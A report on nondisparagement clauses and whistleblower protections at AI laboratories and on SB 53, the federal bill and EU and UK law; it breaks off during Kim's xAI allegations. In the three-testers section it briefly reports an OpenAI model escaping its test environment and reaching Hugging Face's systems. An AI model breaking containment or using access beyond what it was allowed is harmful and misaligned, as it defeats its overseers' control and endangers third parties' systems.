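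Staff may also go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate for good-faith reports. It names federal agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. This is clearer than the 2024 version, in which OpenAI wrote only that it did not prohibit reports to government agencies.

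Journalists are not on the list of outside authorities, and OpenAI counts unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union notes that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. OpenAI offers no equivalent for staff in the United States. The main policy covers only people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it. Former employees, whom the exit agreements had silenced, are mentioned only in the European appendix.

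AIWI, which had sent OpenAI a critique of the first version, found that the new version at least partly met eight of its thirteen recommendations. OpenAI told the group that it had started the revision before receiving the critique. The remaining gaps AIWI listed included that employees had no way to appeal an outcome and that it was unclear how independent the compliance team was from the company's lawyers and executives. AIWI also questioned whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate. A voluntary policy does not normally override a US employer's general freedom to dismiss people without giving a reason. Employees can rely on the law where it forbids the retaliation, but for other concerns they have to trust OpenAI's word, much as former staff had to with the memo.

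### Why exposure worked

OpenAI said it had been correcting its paperwork before the press became involved. If so, it might have dropped the clause for future departing employees anyway. It is harder to believe that OpenAI had already planned to release all former staff, because on 18 May Altman was still offering to deal with old agreements one by one. The general release came only after Vox had the documents.

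Those documents left OpenAI little room to dispute the facts. After the first report, the company could say that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, which was compatible with having threatened to do so. That answer helped much less once readers could see the threat with executives' names beneath it.

Kokotajlo's refusal mattered because almost anyone else who could describe the agreement had promised not to. He could publicly confirm that OpenAI had asked him to sign and that he had refused, without breaking a confidentiality promise. Piper also had anonymous sources, but a company can more easily cast doubt on such sources because nobody else can question them.

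Vox reported that its first article also caused a "firestorm" among OpenAI's staff, and Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns about the restrictions. Even those who did not share Kokotajlo's fears about AI had reason to be angry, since they would all be given the same papers when they left. OpenAI had good reason to take this anger seriously, because much of its value of some $80 billion depended on keeping its staff. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most employees had been ready to follow him to Microsoft, and he was soon back in his job.

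None of this would have had the same effect if OpenAI had been able to defend the term. It never publicly argued that a company should be able to take back earned pay from people who criticise it, and Altman conceded at once that the provision should not have existed. By contrast, in 2026 OpenAI still defended its ban on current and former employees revealing trade secrets, citing industry practice and US national security. Many people outside the company would accept those reasons, so another leak of contracts is unlikely to move OpenAI towards the letter's demand that staff be free to publish confidential warnings as a last resort.

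## Nondisparagement clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had staff promise not to criticise them. Anthropic used nondisparagement clauses in severance agreements until mid-2024. Google DeepMind put a lifelong clause in employment contracts in Britain, but the clause did not draw wide attention until October 2026. Anthropic denies ever linking its clause to vested equity, and the news coverage describes no such link at DeepMind.

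### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's clause became public a few weeks after OpenAI's. Around the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong, wrote on the forum that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he knew this from private information he could not share.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum in early July. He confirmed the company had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission.

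McCandlish also told people who had already signed that they were free to say so, and promised that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. He said he regretted that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them.

OpenAI's release in May 2024 was broader than Anthropic's promise, because it freed most former staff to criticise the company on any subject. Under Anthropic's promise, a former employee could safely write that the company had rushed its testing, but had no such assurance for complaints about pay or management. Some criticism is also hard to classify, such as calling an executive dishonest, which is a personal attack but also bears on whether the public should believe that executive's safety promises.

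Neel Nanda, the DeepMind researcher who signed *A Right to Warn* by name, had worked at Anthropic and signed one of these agreements when he left. He asked McCandlish whether Anthropic still meant to enforce the clause on other subjects. Nanda later said that Anthropic had released him from the whole clause, but that its position on other former employees remained unclear.

Anthropic offered severance in return, which was more conventional than OpenAI's offer because employers do not usually already owe severance. Refusing it can still be hard for someone who has just lost a job.

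In October 2024 Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public document on managing dangerous capabilities. It committed not to impose nondisparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Any nondisparagement clause it still offered would let the signer raise such concerns and disclose the clause itself. Outsiders can hold a company to a published policy more easily than to a forum comment, but Anthropic can revise the policy, and the wording allows clauses that forbid other kinds of criticism.

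### Sofia Liguori breaks her contract

The Google DeepMind dispute began with a resignation over military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, joined the laboratory in 2023 to work on AI that routes power through electrical grids more efficiently. She came to object to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel's government and military, and to the classified AI deal that Google made with the Pentagon in April 2026. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

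She resigned in the third week of October and gave an interview to the BBC, which Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes at length. She told the BBC that, in principle, she was not allowed to criticise Google "for the duration of my life". She decided to speak because she thought the public should know about the military work, and because "talking about facts is not criticizing".

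That last argument would probably not have protected her, since such clauses can cover true statements and she also expressed opinions. She told the BBC that Google's military work made her ashamed to work there, and in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026) she said she was "so disgusted by Google". According to Ette Media, she worried about the legal consequences but thought speaking out was worth it, and she encouraged others to do the same.

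Liguori worked on energy, so she did not directly witness how any military used Google's AI. She told Ette Media that staff and an outside consultancy had warned Google in advance that one of its contracts could facilitate human rights violations. Her account of her colleagues' mood is closer to first-hand evidence. She told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of retaliation and of damaging their careers.

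Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who had left DeepMind earlier that month, told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not good enough for military and classified uses, or for developing superintelligent AI safely in the future. He also wrote on X that the contracts made staff scared to speak out about AI safety and the use of AI in warfare. It is unclear from the coverage whether Kirsch's own contract contained the lifelong clause.

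### What UK staff had signed

Liguori's interview led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and several found similar wording. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) says the Post had reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Liguori has also shared the agreement. There is therefore good evidence that the clause exists, but much less evidence of how widely Google used it.

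Radar Digital notes that the number of people under the lifelong restriction is not public. A proposed union would represent about 1,200 DeepMind employees in London, which gives a rough idea of the office's size. Some of their contracts may not include the clause, and the figure excludes former employees.

This is a nondisparagement clause, so removing it would not free researchers to publish confidential test results. Some coverage, including The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, nevertheless calls it an NDA.

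Wilkins reports that many employees had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job. They therefore did not have the choice Daniel Kokotajlo had when he left OpenAI, which was whether to sign. A DeepMind researcher who became worried after five years would have made the promise before starting work, and refusing to sign a document on the last day would not undo it.

Few new recruits would bargain for the right to criticise an employer they are eager to join, although a researcher with several job offers may have more bargaining power than someone who is leaving. Liguori told Biddle that DeepMind had been "a dream company" to her.

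Judging by public reports, Google had a weaker means of enforcement than OpenAI. It had no reported control over people's equity, so it would presumably have to take legal action against a former employee. Suing a researcher who had warned about military AI would bring the warning far more attention. Steinhorn's article, published six weeks after Liguori resigned, mentions no legal action against her.

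One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". But large companies reuse standard contracts for years, and a lawyer may have included the wording without thinking about AI safety. That would better explain why some employees discovered the clause only after Liguori's interview, since a company trying to intimidate its staff would want them to know about the threat. Google's original motive matters little to employees who have now read the clause and must decide whether to risk breaking it.

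### Google's assurances and the old contracts

Dozens of employees discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban on criticism ends when they leave. The spokesperson added that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and had internal channels for raising concerns.

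These assurances help former staff most. Current employees are still not allowed to criticise Google in public, and the new contracts seem to keep that restriction during employment. This is not surprising, since most employers expect some loyalty from their staff. But current employees also have the most recent knowledge of what the company is doing, and concerns they raise through Google's internal channels go to the company itself.

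Former staff have to trust a promise that may not exist in writing, since no outlet has published a written version. OpenAI, by contrast, sent its former employees a memo. The clause could bind a researcher for decades, long after the executive who gave the assurance has retired. For this reason, DeepMind staff asked Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well. British law protects some public-interest disclosures whatever a contract says, but it does not protect every public criticism.

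If Google never intends to enforce the clause against former employees, it would lose little by deleting it. The company may have needed time for the administrative work of changing many signed contracts, or it may have wanted to keep the clause for a case it considered serious enough. Its public statements do not make clear which explanation is correct.

Existing contracts were still unchanged in early November. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the company was "looking to retroactively amend" them as a result of Liguori's campaign. Such a change would meet the employees' main demand, but the report is plausible rather than confirmed. The article is openly sympathetic to the campaign, quotes no one from Google about the change, and gives no date or draft wording for it.

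The London office was also preparing to vote on a union, which Liguori had supported before she resigned. The organisers want staff to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that would let armies automate killing. According to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that a union may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If that position holds, union recognition alone might not let staff bargain over the nondisparagement clause.

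DeepMind's researchers may have more influence through the threat of leaving. Steinhorn reports that they are hard to replace and that the company's human resources team worries about losing them. A current employee who spoke to the BBC was less confident, saying that people early in their careers could replace those who leave. Both could be right, because a laboratory may depend heavily on a few senior researchers while having plenty of applicants for junior posts.

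### How the three companies' terms compare

The table shows the terms before each company began to withdraw them, followed by what it changed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On leaving with severance; on joining, in some countries outside the US | On joining |
| What they got in return | Vested equity they had already earned | Severance pay, or the job | The job |
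| How long it lasted | No end date | Not public | Life |
| Whether it was secret | Yes | Some agreements were unclear, according to Anthropic | No secrecy term reported |
| What the company changed | Released most former staff in May 2024, except from mutual clauses | Removed the terms from standard agreements from June 2024; promised not to enforce them against safety concerns | Says it does not apply the clause to former staff; ended the lifelong ban for new hires |

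Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier laboratory with a clause as restrictive as DeepMind's. That may well be true of the terms in use in 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic had changed theirs two years earlier, but it is less convincing as a historical comparison. OpenAI's earlier clause also had no end date and put vested equity at risk, though DeepMind's bound people from the day they joined. Liguori could compare only the contracts that had become public.

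### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta has enforced a nondisparagement clause against a prominent former employee, though the dispute was mostly not about AI. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a severance agreement when she left in 2017. In March 2025, after she published *Careless People*, a critical memoir of her time there, an arbitrator granted Meta an emergency order requiring her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was true. In September 2025, a British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta said she had not had to pay anything so far.

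The case shows the risk of relying on a company's restraint. The order came more than seven years after Wynn-Williams signed, and by then a former employee could easily have assumed that nobody would invoke the clause. The case does not show what Meta asks its AI researchers to sign today, which is not public.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation or a wage violation. This change would give little help to an engineer who thought a model was dangerous but believed the company had broken no law. It is unclear whether Microsoft's agreements with AI staff also forbid criticism. Even less is public about xAI's terms. A former xAI engineer's June 2026 lawsuit concerns his dismissal, and coverage of it does not describe a nondisparagement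 clause.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that compares AI developers. The July 2025 edition graded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, partly on their whistleblowing policies. It found that only OpenAI had published its policy in full.

Such an index depends heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell the graders. OpenAI did well on this measure partly because the scandal over its exit agreements had put its treatment of critics under scrutiny. A company can also publish a good policy for reporting concerns internally while its employment contracts forbid public criticism. Graders could have found DeepMind's lifelong clause only by seeing the contracts, as the Post did after Liguori spoke.

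## What the law allows a nondisparagement or secrecy clause to forbid

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's exit agreement or Google DeepMind's lifelong clause, so former staff have had to work out from general law which of their promises are binding. A statute can make a signed promise unenforceable, but in the United States the statutes that do this mostly protect people who report illegal conduct to the authorities. They give much less protection to people who warn the public about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

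### Promises made in exchange for equity already earned

OpenAI's General Release may have lacked consideration (something given in return for a promise), because the company offered only units that had already vested. Under the traditional "pre-existing duty rule" in US contract law, doing what you already owe does not count as consideration. If a company owes an engineer $5,000 and pays only after she promises never to criticise it, she can generally keep the money and still criticise the company.

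OpenAI could have answered that it did not owe the units yet. When employees accepted their equity, they agreed to lose it if they left without signing a release, so letting them keep it was arguably a new benefit. But the grant agreement required only a release of claims. A court could have decided that OpenAI owed the units to anyone who gave up the right to sue, and had given them nothing extra for promising to stay silent.

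OpenAI would then have pointed to its founding agreement, which required a release in a form acceptable to the company. Courts often expect a company to use such discretion in good faith, and adding a lifelong ban on criticism to a document called a release looks like an abuse of that discretion. The employee probably had the better argument, but few people would want to risk $2 million on it. Because of the arbitration clause, a win might not have set a precedent for anyone else.

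The employee's case would have been easier if the equity had counted as wages, because California employers must pay undisputed wages without conditions. But equity may not count as wages. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. OpenAI's PPUs were not stock options, but the company could have made a similar argument about them.

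None of this would help former staff of Anthropic or Google DeepMind much, because Anthropic offered severance pay and DeepMind offered a job, and both are ordinary forms of consideration. Their clauses were probably valid except where another law overrode them.

### Labour law and the McLaren Macomb decision

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector workers in the United States the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act, applied it to severance terms in *McLaren Macomb*. According to the National Law Review, a Michigan hospital had permanently furloughed eleven employees in 2020 and presented each with a severance agreement containing confidentiality and nondisparagement clauses.

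The Board held that the "mere proffer" of an agreement breaks the law if it makes benefits depend on giving up rights under the act, according to Levine, Mastrony and Rinehart in *NLRB Decision Addresses Interaction between Confidentiality and Nondisparagement Provisions in Severance Agreements*. The offer is unlawful even if the employee never signs, and the employee does not have to prove that it kept them quiet. This is sensible for clauses that work mainly through fear, because frightened employees rarely leave evidence of what they would have said.

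The act excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors. It would have protected a junior engineer at OpenAI, but almost certainly not someone who led a team, as Jan Leike did. The people who know most about how a company decides to shorten its testing are often excluded.

A warning about AI may also have too little to do with working conditions for labour law to protect it. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a labour dispute, but the leaflets did not mention it. An engineer who complains that staff must work through the night to finish safety tests is more likely to be protected than one who writes that the finished model endangers the public.

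The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the Board's order in full on 19 September 2024, but on narrower grounds, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Sixth Circuit Affirms NLRB's Expansive Interpretation of Protected Concerted Activity*. Shawe Rosenthal's *Federal Appellate Court Upholds NLRB's Decision Prohibiting Non-Disparagement and Confidentiality Clauses* explains that the court found the hospital should have bargained with the union over the furloughs and should not have offered the agreements directly to employees. The court did not decide whether the clauses themselves were illegal.

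The Board's view of the clauses therefore remained in effect after the appeal, as Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Bypasses NLRB's McLaren Macomb Confidentiality and Non-Disparagement Provisions Holding* notes. That view could change, because the Board often reverses itself when a new president appoints new members. *McLaren Macomb* had itself overturned two decisions from the first Trump administration. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the memo that had told its lawyers to read the decision broadly, which left the decision in place but made vigorous enforcement less likely.

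### California's ban on hiding unlawful acts

California has a separate limit, which the legislature extended in 2021 through the Silenced No More Act. An exit agreement there cannot stop a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. An employer that includes a nondisparagement clause must add a sentence explaining this right.

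The employer must also give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI gave its departing employees seven calendar days, which normally include five business days, so its deadline may have been just long enough.

Unlike most whistleblower laws, the act does not limit whom a former employee may tell, so it can protect an interview with a newspaper. But it still lets employers protect confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts, so it does not help a former employee who wants to reveal a legal but reckless decision.

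### Securities law and the complaint about OpenAI

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as such an action. Gitau and colleagues explain that the SEC does not have to show that the agreement stopped anyone from contacting the SEC.

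The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required employees to give up any SEC whistleblower rewards.

In June 2024, whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyers wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July to ask for an investigation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports that the letter was sent on behalf of "one or more" anonymous people. They alleged that OpenAI had prohibited staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and had forced them to waive whistleblower awards. They also objected to terms that required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

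The lawyers argued that the agreements might break other federal laws too. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* lists the Defend Trade Secrets Act among them. That act protects people who give a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

The allegation that OpenAI had barred contact with the SEC is hard to reconcile with the General Release that Vox published, which let employees give information to state and federal agencies. The complaint may have relied on other agreements with different wording. The allegation about awards looks stronger, because the General Release made employees waive any money that might result from a complaint to an agency, and the SEC had already punished Monolith and others for similar terms.

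OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. It had removed them from its standard exit papers, but correcting a contract does not erase an earlier violation. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording. Senator Chuck Grassley was still concerned about OpenAI's agreements, and wrote to Altman on 1 August that they "may be stifling your employees" from making protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

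The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No outcome appears to have become public since. This is not evidence that OpenAI's agreements were legal, because the SEC can drop a matter without explaining why.

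A ruling against OpenAI would have had a limited effect on safety warnings. A company that tells investors it completed tests it skipped may be breaking securities law, and an employee can report that to the SEC. If the company told investors nothing false, skipping the tests may fall outside the SEC's authority.

### What SB 53 protects

California's *SB 53*, written to protect warnings about AI, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against one who reports them. The bill's sponsors included the nonprofit Encode, from which OpenAI demanded documents about the bill.

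A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition could cover a large share of a laboratory's staff, because everyone in information security helps to prevent the theft of models. It could instead cover only a small safety team, and employees may not know which reading is right until a court decides.

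The danger they report must come from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
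- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves, one at a time, would fall outside the definition because the deaths would not come from a single incident. The definition also would not cover a huge cyberattack that a criminal directed a model to carry out. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof, but even that standard is hard to apply when nobody can calculate whether an untested model is more likely to hurt 40 people or 60.

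SB 53 also helped the rest of the staff by giving them more violations to report. California's general whistleblower law already protected any employee who reported a breach of the law to a government agency. Under SB 53, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it fails to follow that framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the final version exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

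An engineer can treat a skipped test as a legal violation if the company promised the test in its framework, whereas before 2026 skipping it might only have broken a promise.

Under SB 53, covered employees may take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but journalists are not on the list. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. LawAI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger involves no breach of the law, so a protected warning may lead to no action.

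Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof favours them. They have to show that their report was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the company to stop while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. The state's fine for retaliation is much weaker, at up to $10,000, which a company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about every eleven minutes.

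SB 53 does not mention former employees. An exit agreement signed on someone's last day probably falls under the ban, because the signer is still an employee. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the company punishes someone a year after they leave, for example by excluding them from a tender offer.

The law also leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but an amendment removed them, according to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticises the fine print for excluding many jobs and circumstances. "Illusion" is too strong for a law that lets ordinary employees report a broken safety framework, but someone relying on the headlines could easily overestimate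 their protection.

### The federal bill

Elsewhere in the country, workers' protection depends on a mix of federal and state laws. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger," but that private-sector workers generally have to report particular kinds of wrongdoing to be protected. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception.

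Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 to fill this gap. It would let current staff, former employees and contractors report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not require that such a danger threaten a minimum number of deaths.

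Protected disclosures would include those made to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people inside the company with authority to act. An employer could not retaliate against a whistleblower in the terms of their employment or "post-employment", which might well cover exclusion from a tender offer. A whistleblower who won their case would get their job back, along with double back pay and compensation, and no contract could waive these rights.

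The phrase about failing to respond appropriately could cause problems for whistleblowers. Gitau and colleagues argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself by citing any response, however cosmetic. The bill partly addresses this by protecting people who reasonably believe they are reporting such a failure, even if they are wrong.

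A clause can also frighten people who don't know it is unenforceable. The bill would override an NDA once someone had made a protected report, but would not specifically ban clauses that discourage reports. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17. If that ban had existed in 2024, the authorities could have acted against an exit agreement like OpenAI's without waiting for somebody to break it.

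They also want the remedies to mention equity, because courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. Engineers at Anthropic get 44 to 57 percent of their pay in equity, according to self-reported figures the analysis cites, so a remedy based on salary alone would leave out around half of their pay.

The bill had not become law by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

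Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, might take away some of the protection that California already offers. This discussion draft from members of the House of Representatives combined whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the restriction could displace state laws imposing duties on AI developers. If it displaced SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, employees could no longer report a breach of that duty as a violation of state law.

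Federal law might replace it. On 23 July, two of the draft's authors introduced a bill on frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to hire independent auditors each year to check that they do.

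### European Union and British law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader than the American laws. It protects former staff, contractors and shareholders who learned of a breach of certain EU laws through their work, and no agreement can waive its protection. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The EU's AI Office has its own channel for reports.

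The directive protects people who go to the press if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action, usually within three months. It also protects people who go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success. But each member country applies the directive through its own law, and a researcher who works for OpenAI in San Francisco probably cannot rely on it.

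In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any clause void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a likely danger to someone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal or affect more than one person. The Act also covers former workers.

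The rules are stricter for a worker who goes to a journalist. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Normally the worker must also have raised the matter with the employer or an official body first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The rules are looser for exceptionally serious failures.

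British courts also look for information with some factual content. Sofia Liguori's account of staff warning Google that a contract could facilitate human rights violations contains facts that might qualify. Her statement that she was "so disgusted by Google" almost certainly does not, so DeepMind's clause could still apply to it.

### Three former employees and what they could say

Suppose a safety tester who has signed an NDA and a nondisparagement clause leaves a large AI developer in California, then tells the state attorney general that the company's new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. SB 53 was meant to protect this kind of warning. It doesn't mention former employees, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers the tester, but US courts are often unwilling to enforce a contract that would keep the authorities from learning of a grave public danger. The company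 would also look terrible if it tried to enforce one. British law would protect the same report if it went to an appropriate official body, and EU law would protect it if the tester reasonably believed the company was breaching the AI Act.

This tester would have less legal protection if the danger were less extreme. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 might not have protected a tester who foresaw the escape and warned about it, unless the tester also had reason to expect dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage.

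The second tester tells a journalist that the company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. If the promise was in the framework that SB 53 requires, the company has broken the law. The tester could safely report this to the attorney general, but SB 53 does not protect the conversation with the journalist. The Silenced No More Act might, if a court accepted that skipping the test was an unlawful act in the workplace. That would be a new use for a law best known for protecting harassment victims, and the tester would be taking a considerable risk.

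If the company made the promise only in a blog post or a speech, the tester probably loses even that argument. Breaking such a promise is usually legal unless the company misled investors or customers about it. The company could then try to enforce both the NDA and the nondisparagement clause. In Britain, the tester would have a better chance if the missing test put people in danger and the tester had raised it internally first. In the EU, the tester would have to connect the test to a duty under the AI Act and would normally need to report to the authorities before going to the press.

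The third tester publishes an essay arguing that the company cares more about beating its rivals than about safety. The essay uses only public information, so the NDA doesn't restrict it. Of the three disclosures, it does the least damage to the company's legitimate secrets but has the weakest legal protection, because whistleblower laws protect reports of particular facts and dangers. The tester could argue that the nondisparagement clause lacked consideration, or rely on *McLaren Macomb* if they were not a supervisor and could connect the essay to working conditions. Otherwise they would depend on the company's promises. OpenAI's 2024 memo would cover such an essay by most of its former staff, and Anthropic's narrower promise would probably cover it too because the essay is about safety.

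The most serious gap is in the second case. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised the team led by Leike and Sutskever 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported the following year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Nobody has shown that this broke any law, so whistleblower statutes would have given little protection to a former employee who revealed the figures. The commitments that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 are also voluntary.

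SB 53 has narrowed this gap by making some promises enforceable, but companies write their own frameworks and can change them as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company worried about penalties could make its precise promises in blog posts and keep its framework vague. If it then cut a test from six weeks to one, an employee who saw this might find that the company had broken no enforceable promise.

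## Dismissals and lawsuits involving staff who raised concerns

Whistleblower laws forbid companies to punish employees for certain reports, but a dismissed employee has to prove that the report was a reason for the dismissal. The company can nearly always offer another reason. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, faces this problem in the lawsuit he filed in June 2026.

### What an employee has to prove

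To win a retaliation claim, an employee must show that they made a complaint the law protects, that the employer punished them, and that the complaint helped cause the punishment.

It can be harder for a dismissed employee to show that the law protected their complaint than to prove the dismissal. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law or regulation, even if they are wrong. This covers reports to a manager and reports made as part of the employee's job. But an engineer who only argues that the company should spend more on safety has not reported a breach, and the company may generally dismiss them for it.

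Proving that a complaint led to a dismissal is usually the hardest part of a retaliation case, because managers rarely write down an illegal motive. Suppose a tester complains in March that the company skipped a legally required test, then loses their job in April when the company cuts a tenth of its staff. The company may have chosen the tester because of the complaint, or it may have already planned to lay them off. The tester can point to the timing, to changes in the company's stated reasons, or to colleagues with worse records who kept their jobs, but each of these could have an innocent explanation.

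California law makes this easier for employees. As under SB 53, an employee need only show that the complaint contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The state's supreme court confirmed this test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in 2022. Since 2024, Section 98.6 of the code has also presumed retaliation when the punishment comes within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut this. Kim is suing under both sections, but he could not rely on SB 53 because it took effect after he lost his job.

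### Kim's allegations against xAI

xAI hired Kim in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and he built the platform it used to collect training data. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead a team under Jimmy Ba, one of its co-founders. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), the document Kim's lawyers filed to start the case, lists a series of warnings he says he gave:

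- December 2024: He told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that the company was devoting too few resources to safety.
- January 2025: He warned that the chatbot Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons.
- July 2025: He proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions.
- August 2025: He sent the legal department a report on racial discrimination in Grok's behaviour.
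- 12 September 2025: He updated Musk on this work.

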